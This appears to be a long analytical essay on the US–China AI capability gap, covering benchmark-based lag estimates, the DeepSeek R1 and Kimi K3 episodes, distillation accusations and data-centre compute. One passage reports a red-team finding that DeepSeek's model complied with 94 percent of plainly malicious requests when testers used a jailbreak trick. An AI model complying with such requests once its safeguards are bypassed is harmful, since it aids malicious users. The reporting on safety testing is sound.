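In mathematics, V4 came within three points of GPT-5.5 on every test and beat Opus 4.6 on all of them. OTIS-AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth about three points. When the best models all score close to the maximum, a benchmark is *saturated* and can no longer show which one is better. Faulty questions make this worse, because even the best model can lose points on them. A review cited by Stanford HAI estimated that between 2 and 42 percent of the questions on nine widely used benchmarks were invalid.

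V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by 34 points on PortBench and 33 on ARC-AGI-2, and GPT-5.5 itself failed about a fifth of the time on both. Judged by mathematics alone, China would seem to have caught up.

None of the rows shows odds as lopsided as 14 to one, apart from the test on which GPT-5.5 made no mistakes. Even in cybersecurity they are only about five to one. This is because a benchmark mixes easy tasks that both models solve with hard ones that neither does. Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy, medium and hard tasks, with difficulties of 400, 1,030 and 1,660 on the Elo scale. GPT-5.5 would solve 99, 79 and 9 percent of them, for an overall score of 62 or 63 percent. V4 would solve 91, 21 and 1 percent, and score 37 or 38. GPT-5.5's odds of success would be 14 times V4's on every task, but the odds implied by their overall scores would differ by less than a factor of three.

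Why V4 did badly on some benchmarks is less clear. Contamination could explain higher scores on public tests than on private ones, but V4 also trailed on the cybersecurity benchmark, which is public (CAISI estimated its score of 32 percent from a sample of the tasks). PortBench and the cybersecurity test both require a model to work as an *agent*, using software tools over many steps, so V4 may be weaker at long tasks. In an interview quoted by China Daily, Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, similarly described Chinese models as broadly comparable with foreign rivals in basic abilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and the use of tools.

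### Developers' own scores

DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old, implying a lag of about two months instead of eight. The two sides had mostly chosen different tests, and V4 did worse on several that DeepSeek had left out. DeepSeek had not necessarily misreported anything, and CAISI got the same result when it repeated one of DeepSeek's tests, GPQA-Diamond.

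Z.ai, another Chinese company, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and said its coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was probably the best open-weight model for coding. But it scored 42 percent on PortBench, no better than V4, while the older Opus 4.6 scored 60 percent. CAISI judged its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

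American developers also report higher scores for their models than independent testers do. *Close, But How Close?* (2026), from the AI safety research programme SPAR, compared 194 scores published by developers with independent scores for the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' scores were five percentage points higher on average, and this gap did not differ significantly between Chinese and American companies. A difference as large as the one observed would turn up by chance 29 percent of the time. With so few pairs, the comparison could miss a modest difference, but it gives no reason to discount Chinese scores more heavily than American ones.

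SPAR's check can detect inflated scores, but not whether a developer chose benchmarks that favor its model, which was the main problem with DeepSeek's comparison. A developer can report every result accurately and still give the wrong impression by leaving out the tests its model fails.

### Objections to CAISI's method and position

CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag depends on how it scores models. It gives each model a single ability score, as if the model were equally advanced in every subject. V4 beat Opus 4.6 in mathematics but got a much lower overall rating, so its lag must vary by subject. CAISI also assumes that every question separates strong models from weak ones equally well, which is unlikely.

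The estimated lag also depends on which tests CAISI uses and how it weights them. CAISI counted each domain equally, so ARC-AGI-2, the only abstract reasoning test among the nine, counted as much as the three mathematics tests combined. When it evaluated GLM-5.2 in July, it dropped ARC-AGI-2 and added a second cybersecurity benchmark, ExploitBench, so the lags of eight months and six months come from different sets of tests. V4 had done badly on ARC-AGI-2, so dropping that test may have made the Chinese models look closer to the American ones.

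Small differences in procedure can also change scores by more than the gaps being measured. CAISI found that scores on mathematics benchmarks were 5 to 10 percent lower when testers did not use the wording Z.ai recommended for the questions. That change is larger than most of the differences between the leading models in mathematics. CAISI also gave every model the same agent software and the same limit on the amount of text it could use, which is fair but may hold back a model that works best with software designed for it. For the July tests, it switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so the results measure what those models can do rather than what the public can get them to do.

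CAISI keeps PortBench private so that it doesn't end up in models' training data, but this also means nobody outside CAISI can check it for a bias towards American models.

CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry, so it has some reason to find that America is ahead. In 2025 NIST, the department's standards agency, announced earlier results under the headline *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, and described DeepSeek's models as possible risks to national security. But CAISI has also published results that favour China. V4 cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the most comparable American model, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs. Other testers have found similar lags, which is the best safeguard against CAISI's possible bias.

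### Other estimates of the lag

The research group Epoch AI has its own index, which also uses IRT to combine scores from many benchmarks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives cybersecurity results from the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's AI testing body. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 calculated how far Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, then the newest Chinese flagship, trailed the US frontier on two indexes.

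| Source | Chinese models | What it covers | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best at each date, 2023–25 | General ability | 7 on average (range 4–14) |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, January–May 2026 | General ability | 4, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4 |
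| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cybersecurity | 4–7 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | Epoch AI's index | 4.4–5.3 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 |

For each day, Epoch AI measures the lag as the time since the best American model last scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within a point of each other as equal. The lag was longest, at 14 months, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4 in May 2024. By December 2025, when the data end, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, which was then eight months old.

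The measured gap can change by months depending on the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. In its 2026 study of open-weight models, the best of which were Chinese that spring, Epoch AI counted a model as having caught up if the older American model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months under that rule and six months if the newer model had to score higher.

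The choice of index can matter even more. The testing company Artificial Analysis gives agent tasks and short coding problems 58 percent of the weight in its index, by scaling01's count. Kimi K3 was less than two months behind on that index but about five months behind on Epoch AI's. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) estimated the model's overall cybersecurity rating from only one benchmark, so the margin of error was unusually wide.

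In UK AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 matched American models from four months earlier on 70 short cybersecurity tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a model from nearly seven months earlier. The institute considers the second result weaker evidence because it had fewer such simulations, but the longer lag fits CAISI's finding that Chinese models fall further behind on long tasks. For open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

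Most of these estimates fall between four and eight months, even though the testers used different questions and rules. CAISI and UK AISI work together closely, so their agreement is weaker evidence, but Epoch AI is a private group with its own index. Some Chinese experts see a smaller gap. Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that it had shrunk from two or three years to two or three months since DeepSeek's breakthrough.

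### Looking back and looking ahead

A capability lag looks back, so it doesn't say how long the trailing side will need to catch up. Suppose the leader is G points ahead and gains a points a year, while the follower gains b points a year. Then

lag looking back = G ÷ a, and time to reach the leader's present level = G ÷ b.

If the leader is 8 points ahead and gains 16 a year, the follower is six months behind, because it is now where the leader was six months ago. But if the follower gains only 10 points a year, it will need nearly ten months to reach the leader's current level, and by then the leader will have improved further. The two lags are equal only when both sides improve at the same rate.

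scaling01 worked out both for Chinese models. Looking back, the trend lines put them about six months behind. Looking ahead, the Chinese trend would reach the estimated level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, an American model launched in April 2026, in March 2027, 11 months after the launch. The plausible range ran from late December 2026 to June 2027. This assumes that recent rates will continue, but it names a specific level and a date, so anyone can check it.

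A lag can also stay the same while the difference in ability grows. UK AISI measures AI progress in cybersecurity by the length of the tasks that models can complete reliably, based on the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If a country is eight months behind, the leader's models can handle tasks twice as long as its own at the slower rate, and 3.3 times as long at the faster one.

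The capability gap can grow even as the lag in months shrinks. UK AISI's estimate of open models' lag fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months, which moved the midpoint from 8 months to 5.5. If the doubling time for task length fell from 8 months to 4.7 over the same period, the leader's advantage in task length would have risen slightly, from 2 times to 2.25 times.

### Models that companies hold back

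Public comparisons leave out models that the public can't use. CAISI's spring comparison with V4 covered only publicly released models, so it excluded Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations. In July, CAISI tested Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview scored 57 percent, GPT-5.5 scored 41 and GLM-5.2 scored 21. GLM-5.2 trailed the best American model on general release in CAISI's table by 19 points and the best model in the table by 36.

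Capability lags are less sensitive to this. Adding a stronger American model at the top doesn't change the date when American models first passed the Chinese level. But the time between finishing a model and releasing it can distort a lag. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before its launch. If American companies typically waited that long and Chinese companies released theirs at once, the true lag would be six weeks longer than the public one. scaling01 thinks American companies' longer safety testing adds about a month. Chinese companies may hold models back too, but outsiders don't know for how long.

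Delayed releases also make the score gap fluctuate. The gap can narrow for months while American companies hold back their best models, then widen in a week when they release them, even though little has changed inside the labs.

### Readings from the second half of 2026

Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, put the gap at an average of 10 to 15 percent over the year to mid-2026, then 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The next figure in the series was the 3 percent that China Daily reported in October, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. Neither news article explains what the percentages measure. They are good evidence that Chinese models were catching up on whichever tests Bloomberg Intelligence used, but they can't be converted into months or odds. SPAR found in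 March that the gap could be anywhere from 1.4 to 6.8 percent depending on which of three measures it used, a wider spread than the fall from 6 percent to 3.

In early autumn, a Mozilla report estimated that Chinese open-weight models were only four months behind, according to the Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

By the end of the year the gap seemed to be widening. In November, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index, higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted. New scores may not be strictly comparable with old ones, because Epoch AI has also changed the index's statistical model (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). Later in November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*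 (Ahmed, 2026) warned that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

The gap widened most sharply on the Artificial Analysis index. On 8 December American models held all of the top ten places, according to *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was twelfth with 47 points, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. In January the two countries' best models had been four points apart.

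Chinese models had also lost some of their price advantage. In the spring, CAISI had found V4 cheaper than its nearest American equivalent on most tests. Later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 points at an average cost of $1.01 per task, while Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08, though GLM-5.4 is just one expensive Chinese model.

The increase from 4 points to 18 overstates how much further China fell behind during the year, because Artificial Analysis changed the test. The new version gives 60 percent of its weight to questions that are not public and 55 percent to complex agent tasks, the kinds of test on which CAISI found V4 weakest. Part of the increase was therefore probably an existing gap that the old version didn't measure. But Huxiu reports that the gap grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score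 by one. If both gaps were measured on the new version, as they appear to have been, the last six points reflect better American models, not a harder test.

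## DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3: two reported ends to the American lead

Prominent Americans have twice concluded, after the release of a new Chinese model, that their country's lead in AI was gone or soon would be. The first model was DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, and the second was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026. Both were good models, but the first reports about each claimed more than the evidence supported.

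### R1 and the "Sputnik moment"

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a *reasoning model*, which works through a problem step by step before it answers. OpenAI had previewed a reasoning model, o1, four months earlier, and by DeepSeek's figures R1 did about as well as o1 on many mathematics and programming tests. Anyone could download R1. DeepSeek also sold access at $2.19 per million output *tokens* (short pieces of text), while OpenAI charged $60 for o1.

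The alarm came a week later, when DeepSeek's free phone app reached the top of Apple's American download chart. On 26 January the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". The next day Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent, erasing about $590 billion of the chipmaker's value, then the largest one-day loss for any company in American history. President Trump called R1's release a "wake-up call" for American industry.

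Investors seem to have reasoned that if a good model needed few chips, Nvidia would sell fewer. But cheaper AI could lead people to use more of it, and anyone who wanted to run R1 needed chips, as the blogger Zvi points out in *On Kimi K3*. Nvidia's shares had recovered by June, and in July the company was worth $4 trillion, more than before the fall. The one-day loss is good evidence of how surprised investors were, but it is a poor way to judge R1 against American models.

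The Sputnik comparison was also loose, because the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, whereas R1 followed OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek had quickly and cheaply reproduced a method that OpenAI had kept secret. Zvi thinks the reaction also owed much to luck and presentation. The app showed users the model's reasoning, which OpenAI hid, and DeepSeek released it just before American companies brought out their next models. In his view, it was clear within two weeks that those companies were still ahead. Many people had seen DeepSeek narrow the gap and assumed it would soon take the lead. He calls the result a "missile gap" style story.

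### What the $5.6 million paid for

Much of the shock came from a price. DeepSeek was said to have built a model as good as America's best for under $6 million. The figure came from its technical report on V3, the model it later turned into R1. Training V3 had taken 2.788 million hours of work by Nvidia H800 chips, and DeepSeek assumed that a chip cost $2 an hour to rent:

2.788 million × $2 = $5.576 million.

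The quoted figure covers one successful training run. DeepSeek wrote in the same report that it excludes earlier research and experiments. The figure also leaves out salaries and the price of buying chips instead of renting them. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips for about 57 days. Buying them at $30,000 each would have cost about $61 million, eleven times the quoted figure. The extra training that turned V3 into R1 came later, and DeepSeek put its cost at $294,000.

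So DeepSeek reported the number honestly, but people mistakenly compared the cost of one training run with the entire budgets of American companies. Zvi likens this to comparing what one shopper spends on apples with what another spends on food. It is fairer to compare it with the cost of a single American run. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that January that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He had a reason to play down a competitor, and Anthropic had trained that model months earlier, when the same work cost more. Even so, DeepSeek had probably spent several times less, which is impressive, though not the hundredfold saving many people imagined.

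### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek, September 2025

CAISI published its evaluation on 30 September 2025, more than eight months after R1 came out. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The table shows some of the scores, in percent, taken from a later CAISI report that compared them with another Chinese model's.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | DeepSeek V3.1 (August 2025) | OpenAI GPT-5 (August 2025) |
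|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 87.5 | 89.0 | 89.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 72.6 | 79.3 | 86.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 58.3 | 77.6 | 91.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 25.4 | 54.8 | 63.0 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 16.7 | 40.0 | 73.5 |

R1 scored far below GPT-5, but GPT-5 came out nearly seven months later, so the comparison doesn't show whether R1 had matched the American frontier in January. For that, CAISI would have had to test R1 against o1. V3.1 and GPT-5 are a fairer comparison because they came out in the same month. V3.1 was almost level with GPT-5 in general knowledge, where all the scores were close, and 33 points behind in cybersecurity. It did better against Anthropic's Opus 4, released in May, beating it by 11 points in mathematics.

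DeepSeek's price advantage had also shrunk. According to NIST, one American model performed about as well as V3.1 and cost 35 percent less. DeepSeek's safeguards were much weaker too. When testers used a common trick for getting round them, the company's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Even so, DeepSeek's downloads had risen nearly 1,000 percent since January.

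Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the results showed DeepSeek "trailing far behind". That was fair for cybersecurity but not for general knowledge, so the official summary exaggerated the American lead. The January headlines had made the opposite mistake, exaggerating the loss of that lead.

### Kimi K3 and the Arena rankings

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion *parameters*, the numbers a model learns in training, it was the largest open-weight model yet. Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model this powerful until early 2027.

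Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* made the boldest claim, that America's "commanding lead" was gone. The evidence came largely from users' votes on Arena. K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the parts of a website or app that users see). In Arena's broader text ranking, K3 had passed Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until Fable 5 arrived in June.

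Those results showed that K3 led in one kind of programming and had overtaken a model that Anthropic had recently replaced. The article itself described K3 as catching up with the frontier of "just weeks ago", which would still be a lag, though a very short one. Under the title "China has caught up in frontier AI", Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, similarly put the gap at "a matter of weeks" (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*).

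Moonshot itself acknowledged in its announcement that K3 trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, and MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* quoted its admission of a "noticeable gap in user experience". DeepSeek had likewise explained which costs its $5.6 million figure excluded. Both qualifications were lost as the stories were repeated, just as the footnote about Soviet missile capacity was lost in John Eisenhower's summary for the White House.

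The market's reaction was milder this time. Google's shares fell 4.4 percent on the day, SpaceX's 3.1 percent and Nvidia's a little over 2 percent. Technology shares fell again that Friday. Some of these declines may have been unrelated to K3.

A preliminary, unofficial calculation put K3's score on Epoch AI's index exactly on the trend line of earlier Chinese models, about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. A model can be on trend and still look like a sudden advance, because companies release models at intervals. Suppose a Chinese company releases a model every six months, each four months behind the American frontier at release. Just before the next release, the old model is ten months behind. The new one cuts the lag to four months, so anyone who measures the gap only on release days will always find that China has just caught up a great deal, even though the company is advancing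 no faster than before.

### The joint tests of 23 July

A week after the release, the British and American testing bodies published a joint assessment of K3's cyber abilities. The main benchmark was ExploitBench, the 41-task test of turning software flaws into attacks. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that K3 scored 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for the leading American models. GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model in this field, scored 24.4 percent. K3 did not reach the most serious level of attack on any task, while the leading American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41.

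In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, and the two most reliable American models finished it six and seven times. No one was defending the simulated network, so finishing the attack does not show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

UK AISI and CAISI called these results preliminary. They ran only a few tests because of the way Moonshot was hosting the model, and they again switched off the American models' safeguards. The tests also covered only cybersecurity, which may have been an unusually weak area for K3. The results show that K3 had not caught up in everything, but they don't measure its general ability.

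The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests why. Moonshot may have trained K3 partly on answers from Anthropic's Claude models, which refuse many requests for help with cyberattacks. K3 would then have seen many examples of Claude writing code but few of it hacking. Moonshot may instead have left out hacking examples on purpose, or K3 may just be weaker at long, difficult problems, as other Chinese models have been.

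### The accusation of copying

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had made that accusation officially. "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable," he wrote in a post quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). He also said Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips in Thailand.

*Distillation* means training one model on another's outputs. A company sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Answers that include the reasoning are especially useful, because the company's model can learn the method as well as the result. The company can also use the stronger model to grade its own model's work. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and the dispute is over distilling a competitor's model when the competitor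 forbids it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published that February, had already accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed 3.4 million of these to Moonshot, partly because details of the traffic matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In September, according to a summary by the Chinese financial site 金融界, *偷把用户请求转接Claude？* (2026), Anthropic said Moonshot had held more than 23 million exchanges through 5,380 accounts between May and July. It also accused Moonshot of secretly forwarding its own customers' requests to Claude, so that people who thought they were using Kimi got Claude's answers.

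If that is true, nobody who tested Kimi through Moonshot's service in those months could be certain which model had replied. Since Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, testers have been able to avoid this problem by running the model on other companies' computers.

China rejected the White House's accusation and insisted that its AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) reports that several AI experts called the charge political, complained that officials had offered no evidence, and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. It also quotes a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, who joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in the 15 days between Fable's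 release on 1 July and K3's.

Xian's reply is weaker than it sounds. Axios dates Fable 5 to June, and Gordon (2026) was already quoting its price in Fortune on 16 June. Moonshot could also have built most of K3 first and used Fable's answers only at the end. Another common retort is that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, which Fortune (2026) mentioned when reporting the February accusations. That may leave Anthropic poorly placed to complain, but it has no bearing on what Moonshot did.

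On the public evidence, Moonshot probably distilled Claude on a large scale, but it is much less certain how much that contributed to K3. Chris McGuire, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), notes that K3 often identifies itself as Claude. This alone proves little, because a model could pick up the habit from the large amount of Claude's writing on the web. Anthropic's account figures are more specific, and its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) records one distillation case involving a model of the Fable or Mythos class. But Anthropic competes with Moonshot and campaigns for tighter controls on chip exports, and outsiders can't inspect its logs.

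### Whether a copied advance is real

Distillation can supply only part of the data needed to train a model. In *pretraining*, the first and usually most expensive stage, a developer trains the model on trillions of tokens of text. In *post-training*, the developer teaches the model to reason, use tools and answer well. If each of the 23 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, Moonshot would have collected about 46 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of what pretraining requires but a great deal for post-training. The newsletter interconnect describes distillation as only a shortcut to post-training data.

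Estimates of K3's abilities fit that division. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Zvi cites, put K3's pretraining about eight months behind the American frontier, and Zvi judges its post-training to be closer. Moonshot says its changes to the model's design yield about 2.5 times as much ability from the same compute as K3's predecessor, K2. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, thought distillation could not explain away K3's performance. He rated it about equal to the best public models of early 2026 in long programming sessions. His opinion carries some weight because his employer competes with Moonshot.

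K3's origin makes no difference to anyone who uses it or has to defend against someone who does. The Soviet atomic bomb of 1949 worked even though spies had helped to produce it. Copying a capability can also hurt the company that paid to develop it. McGuire worries that American firms will be unable to justify spending billions on models that others can imitate for almost nothing.

Copying matters more for forecasts. A company that learns from a leader's answers can stay close behind, but it needs a leader to learn from. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. This helps a company follow quickly but doesn't help it get ahead. So if distillation explains much of the narrowing, it would be a mistake to extend the trend until Chinese models overtake American ones. It would be equally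 mistaken to assume that Chinese companies could make no progress without it. They also do original work, and no one has yet seen how they would fare if American companies blocked distillation.

### How long each claim took to check

| Claim | When people made it | What tested it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek matched American companies for $5.6 million | January 2025 | DeepSeek's own V3 report | None, as it was already public |
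| R1 had ended or nearly ended the American lead | January 2025 | New American models, then CAISI's evaluation | Two weeks, then eight months |
| K3 had erased the American lead | July 2026 | The joint UK AISI and CAISI tests, in one field | About a week |
| Moonshot distilled Fable to build K3 | July 2026 | Anthropic's figures, from an interested party | Seven weeks, with no independent check |

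American intelligence took nearly four years to correct its missile forecasts, mainly because it could not see the missiles, but testers could use K3 as soon as Moonshot released it. The distillation claim has been the slowest to resolve because the evidence is in company and government files. Anyone could have checked the cost claim on the first day by reading what DeepSeek had written.

Although the checking was quick, people reacted hastily before the results were out. Nvidia's shareholders had lost $590 billion long before CAISI reported, and Kratsios made his accusation the day before the joint tests came out.

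### Low prices, open weights and a shorter lag

The Chinese models did have low prices per token, though the prices varied a lot. In June 2026 DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million tokens of output and Fable 5 cost $50, or 14 times as much. K3 cost more than V4 Pro, at $15. It also tended to use more tokens, which can cancel out a lower price per token. One tester found that K3 cost more than Fable to run on a set of word puzzles, so at those prices it must have used more than three times as many tokens.

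The release of open weights was a lasting change in both episodes. A company can withdraw an app or raise its price, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded or stop them from removing the safeguards. K3's size limits who can run it. Even at half a byte per parameter, it would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Most users must therefore rent powerful chips, and American firms design nearly all of those.

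The lag had also shortened. Zvi estimates that DeepSeek was roughly eight months behind at the time of R1, and that K3 was at least four months behind and probably six. McGuire put China six to eight months behind in July 2026. These are judgments, but they agree with the testers' estimates that the gap had narrowed but not closed.

Moonshot introduced K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October and released its weights on 4 November. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models on the Artificial Analysis index. That gap probably dates from early November, because Huxiu's count a month later put the best Chinese model 18 points behind.

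The new model did much better in cybersecurity, where K3 had done so badly. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found it level with an American model from June on three new simulated networks, all with stronger defences than the one K3 had faced. Moonshot had largely overcome K3's weakness in three months. But the best American models had also improved, and AISI concluded that its July estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap still broadly held.

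## Computing power: chips and data centres

Measuring computing power is the part of the AI comparison most like counting missiles. Chipmakers publish how fast their chips run. A large data centre takes years to build and needs rows of cooling machines outdoors. Commercial satellites can photograph these sites, much as Corona photographed Soviet missile bases, though they can't see the chips inside.

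A Huawei campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, published by Epoch AI in November 2026, Cottier and Bye estimated that it had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

### From cooling towers to chips

The Horinger campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Those in the north zone have few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye assumed that they hold no powerful AI chips and included only the remaining four buildings.

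Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group turns cooling equipment into electrical power. Nearly all the electricity that computers use ends up as heat, so the cooling shows how much they can draw. Analysts count the units, measure the fans and look up what similar products can do. Then

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ overhead,

where IT power is the electricity available to the computers, and the overhead allows for heat from other equipment. The four buildings came to 286 megawatts. By August three of them were running. In some pictures the fans had left coloured smears, which showed that they were turning.

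Cottier and Bye inferred the number of chips from estimates of Huawei's sales, allowing four months between a sale and first use, and arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. They then converted these into *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100s (a chip from 2022) that could do as much arithmetic per second. A 910C counts as about 0.76 of an H100, and the total comes to about 81,000.

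The Colossus 2 figure has firmer support. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) takes its chip numbers from SpaceX's S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. It uses the site's cooling equipment and gas turbines to check that a planned expansion had happened. The Horinger figures below come mainly from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026).

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
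| AI chips | 113,000 Huawei | About 440,000 Nvidia |
| IT power in use | 170 megawatts | 946 megawatts |
| H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
| H100-equivalents per megawatt | About 480 | About 1,180 |
| Projected H100-equivalents | 141,000 in early 2028 | 1,824,000 in early 2027 |

Horinger has 18 percent of Colossus 2's power but only 7 percent of its compute, because Nvidia's newer chips do about two and a half times as much arithmetic with the same electricity. The choice of measure can also change which site comes first. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks a 1,037-megawatt site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, ahead of Colossus 2.

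### How far off the estimate could be

Product specifications suggest that the cooling model's estimates could be as much as twice or as little as half the true value. In practice they have fallen between 77 and 118 percent of independent figures, though this slightly overstates the model's accuracy because Epoch AI adjusted it to fit some of the same figures. The worst mistakes come from misidentifying the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

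Going from power to chips adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI assumed that about 76 percent of Horinger's racks were full, the reported average for the district, and had no direct evidence of which chips were in them. Some Amazon data centres hold tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious outdoor cooling, so the north zone may hold more AI chips than it appears to.

Cottier and Bye therefore give a wide range, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Even the top of that range is only 13 percent of Colossus 2's computing power. The two sites would be equal only if the Horinger estimate were about 14 times too low, and none of the known errors is nearly that large.

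The 7 percent figure compares only two sites, so it is weak evidence of the overall gap between the two countries. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, but China could have many smaller ones. Epoch AI's database covers an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI compute, and its coverage is best in the United States.

### Huawei's output and Nvidia's

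Chip production is a broader measure of computing power than any single data centre. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei would make about 1.5 million AI chips to Nvidia's 5.9 million, and its chips are much weaker. Its total output would equal about 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips, compared with 23 million for Nvidia.

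Huawei's main bottleneck is *high-bandwidth memory*, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of Huawei's 2026 chips depend on foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled before American restrictions took effect or have smuggled in since. The smuggling part of the estimate is a guess based on unusual revenue at two distributors. The stockpile should run out this year. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

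This forecast is based on factory capacity, the method that misled American analysts about Soviet bombers. It is more reliable here because Huawei has a strong incentive to make as many chips as it can. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that the company can't fill its orders at home. The forecast could still be too low if Chinese memory factories expand faster than expected. On optimistic assumptions, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, roughly a sixth of Nvidia's expected output in 2028.

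H100-equivalents also measure only arithmetic. Huawei does better on memory speed, and it links far more chips into a single system than Nvidia does, which can partly make up for the weakness of each chip. But its software is less mature, so its chips probably spend more time idle.

### China's advantage in electricity

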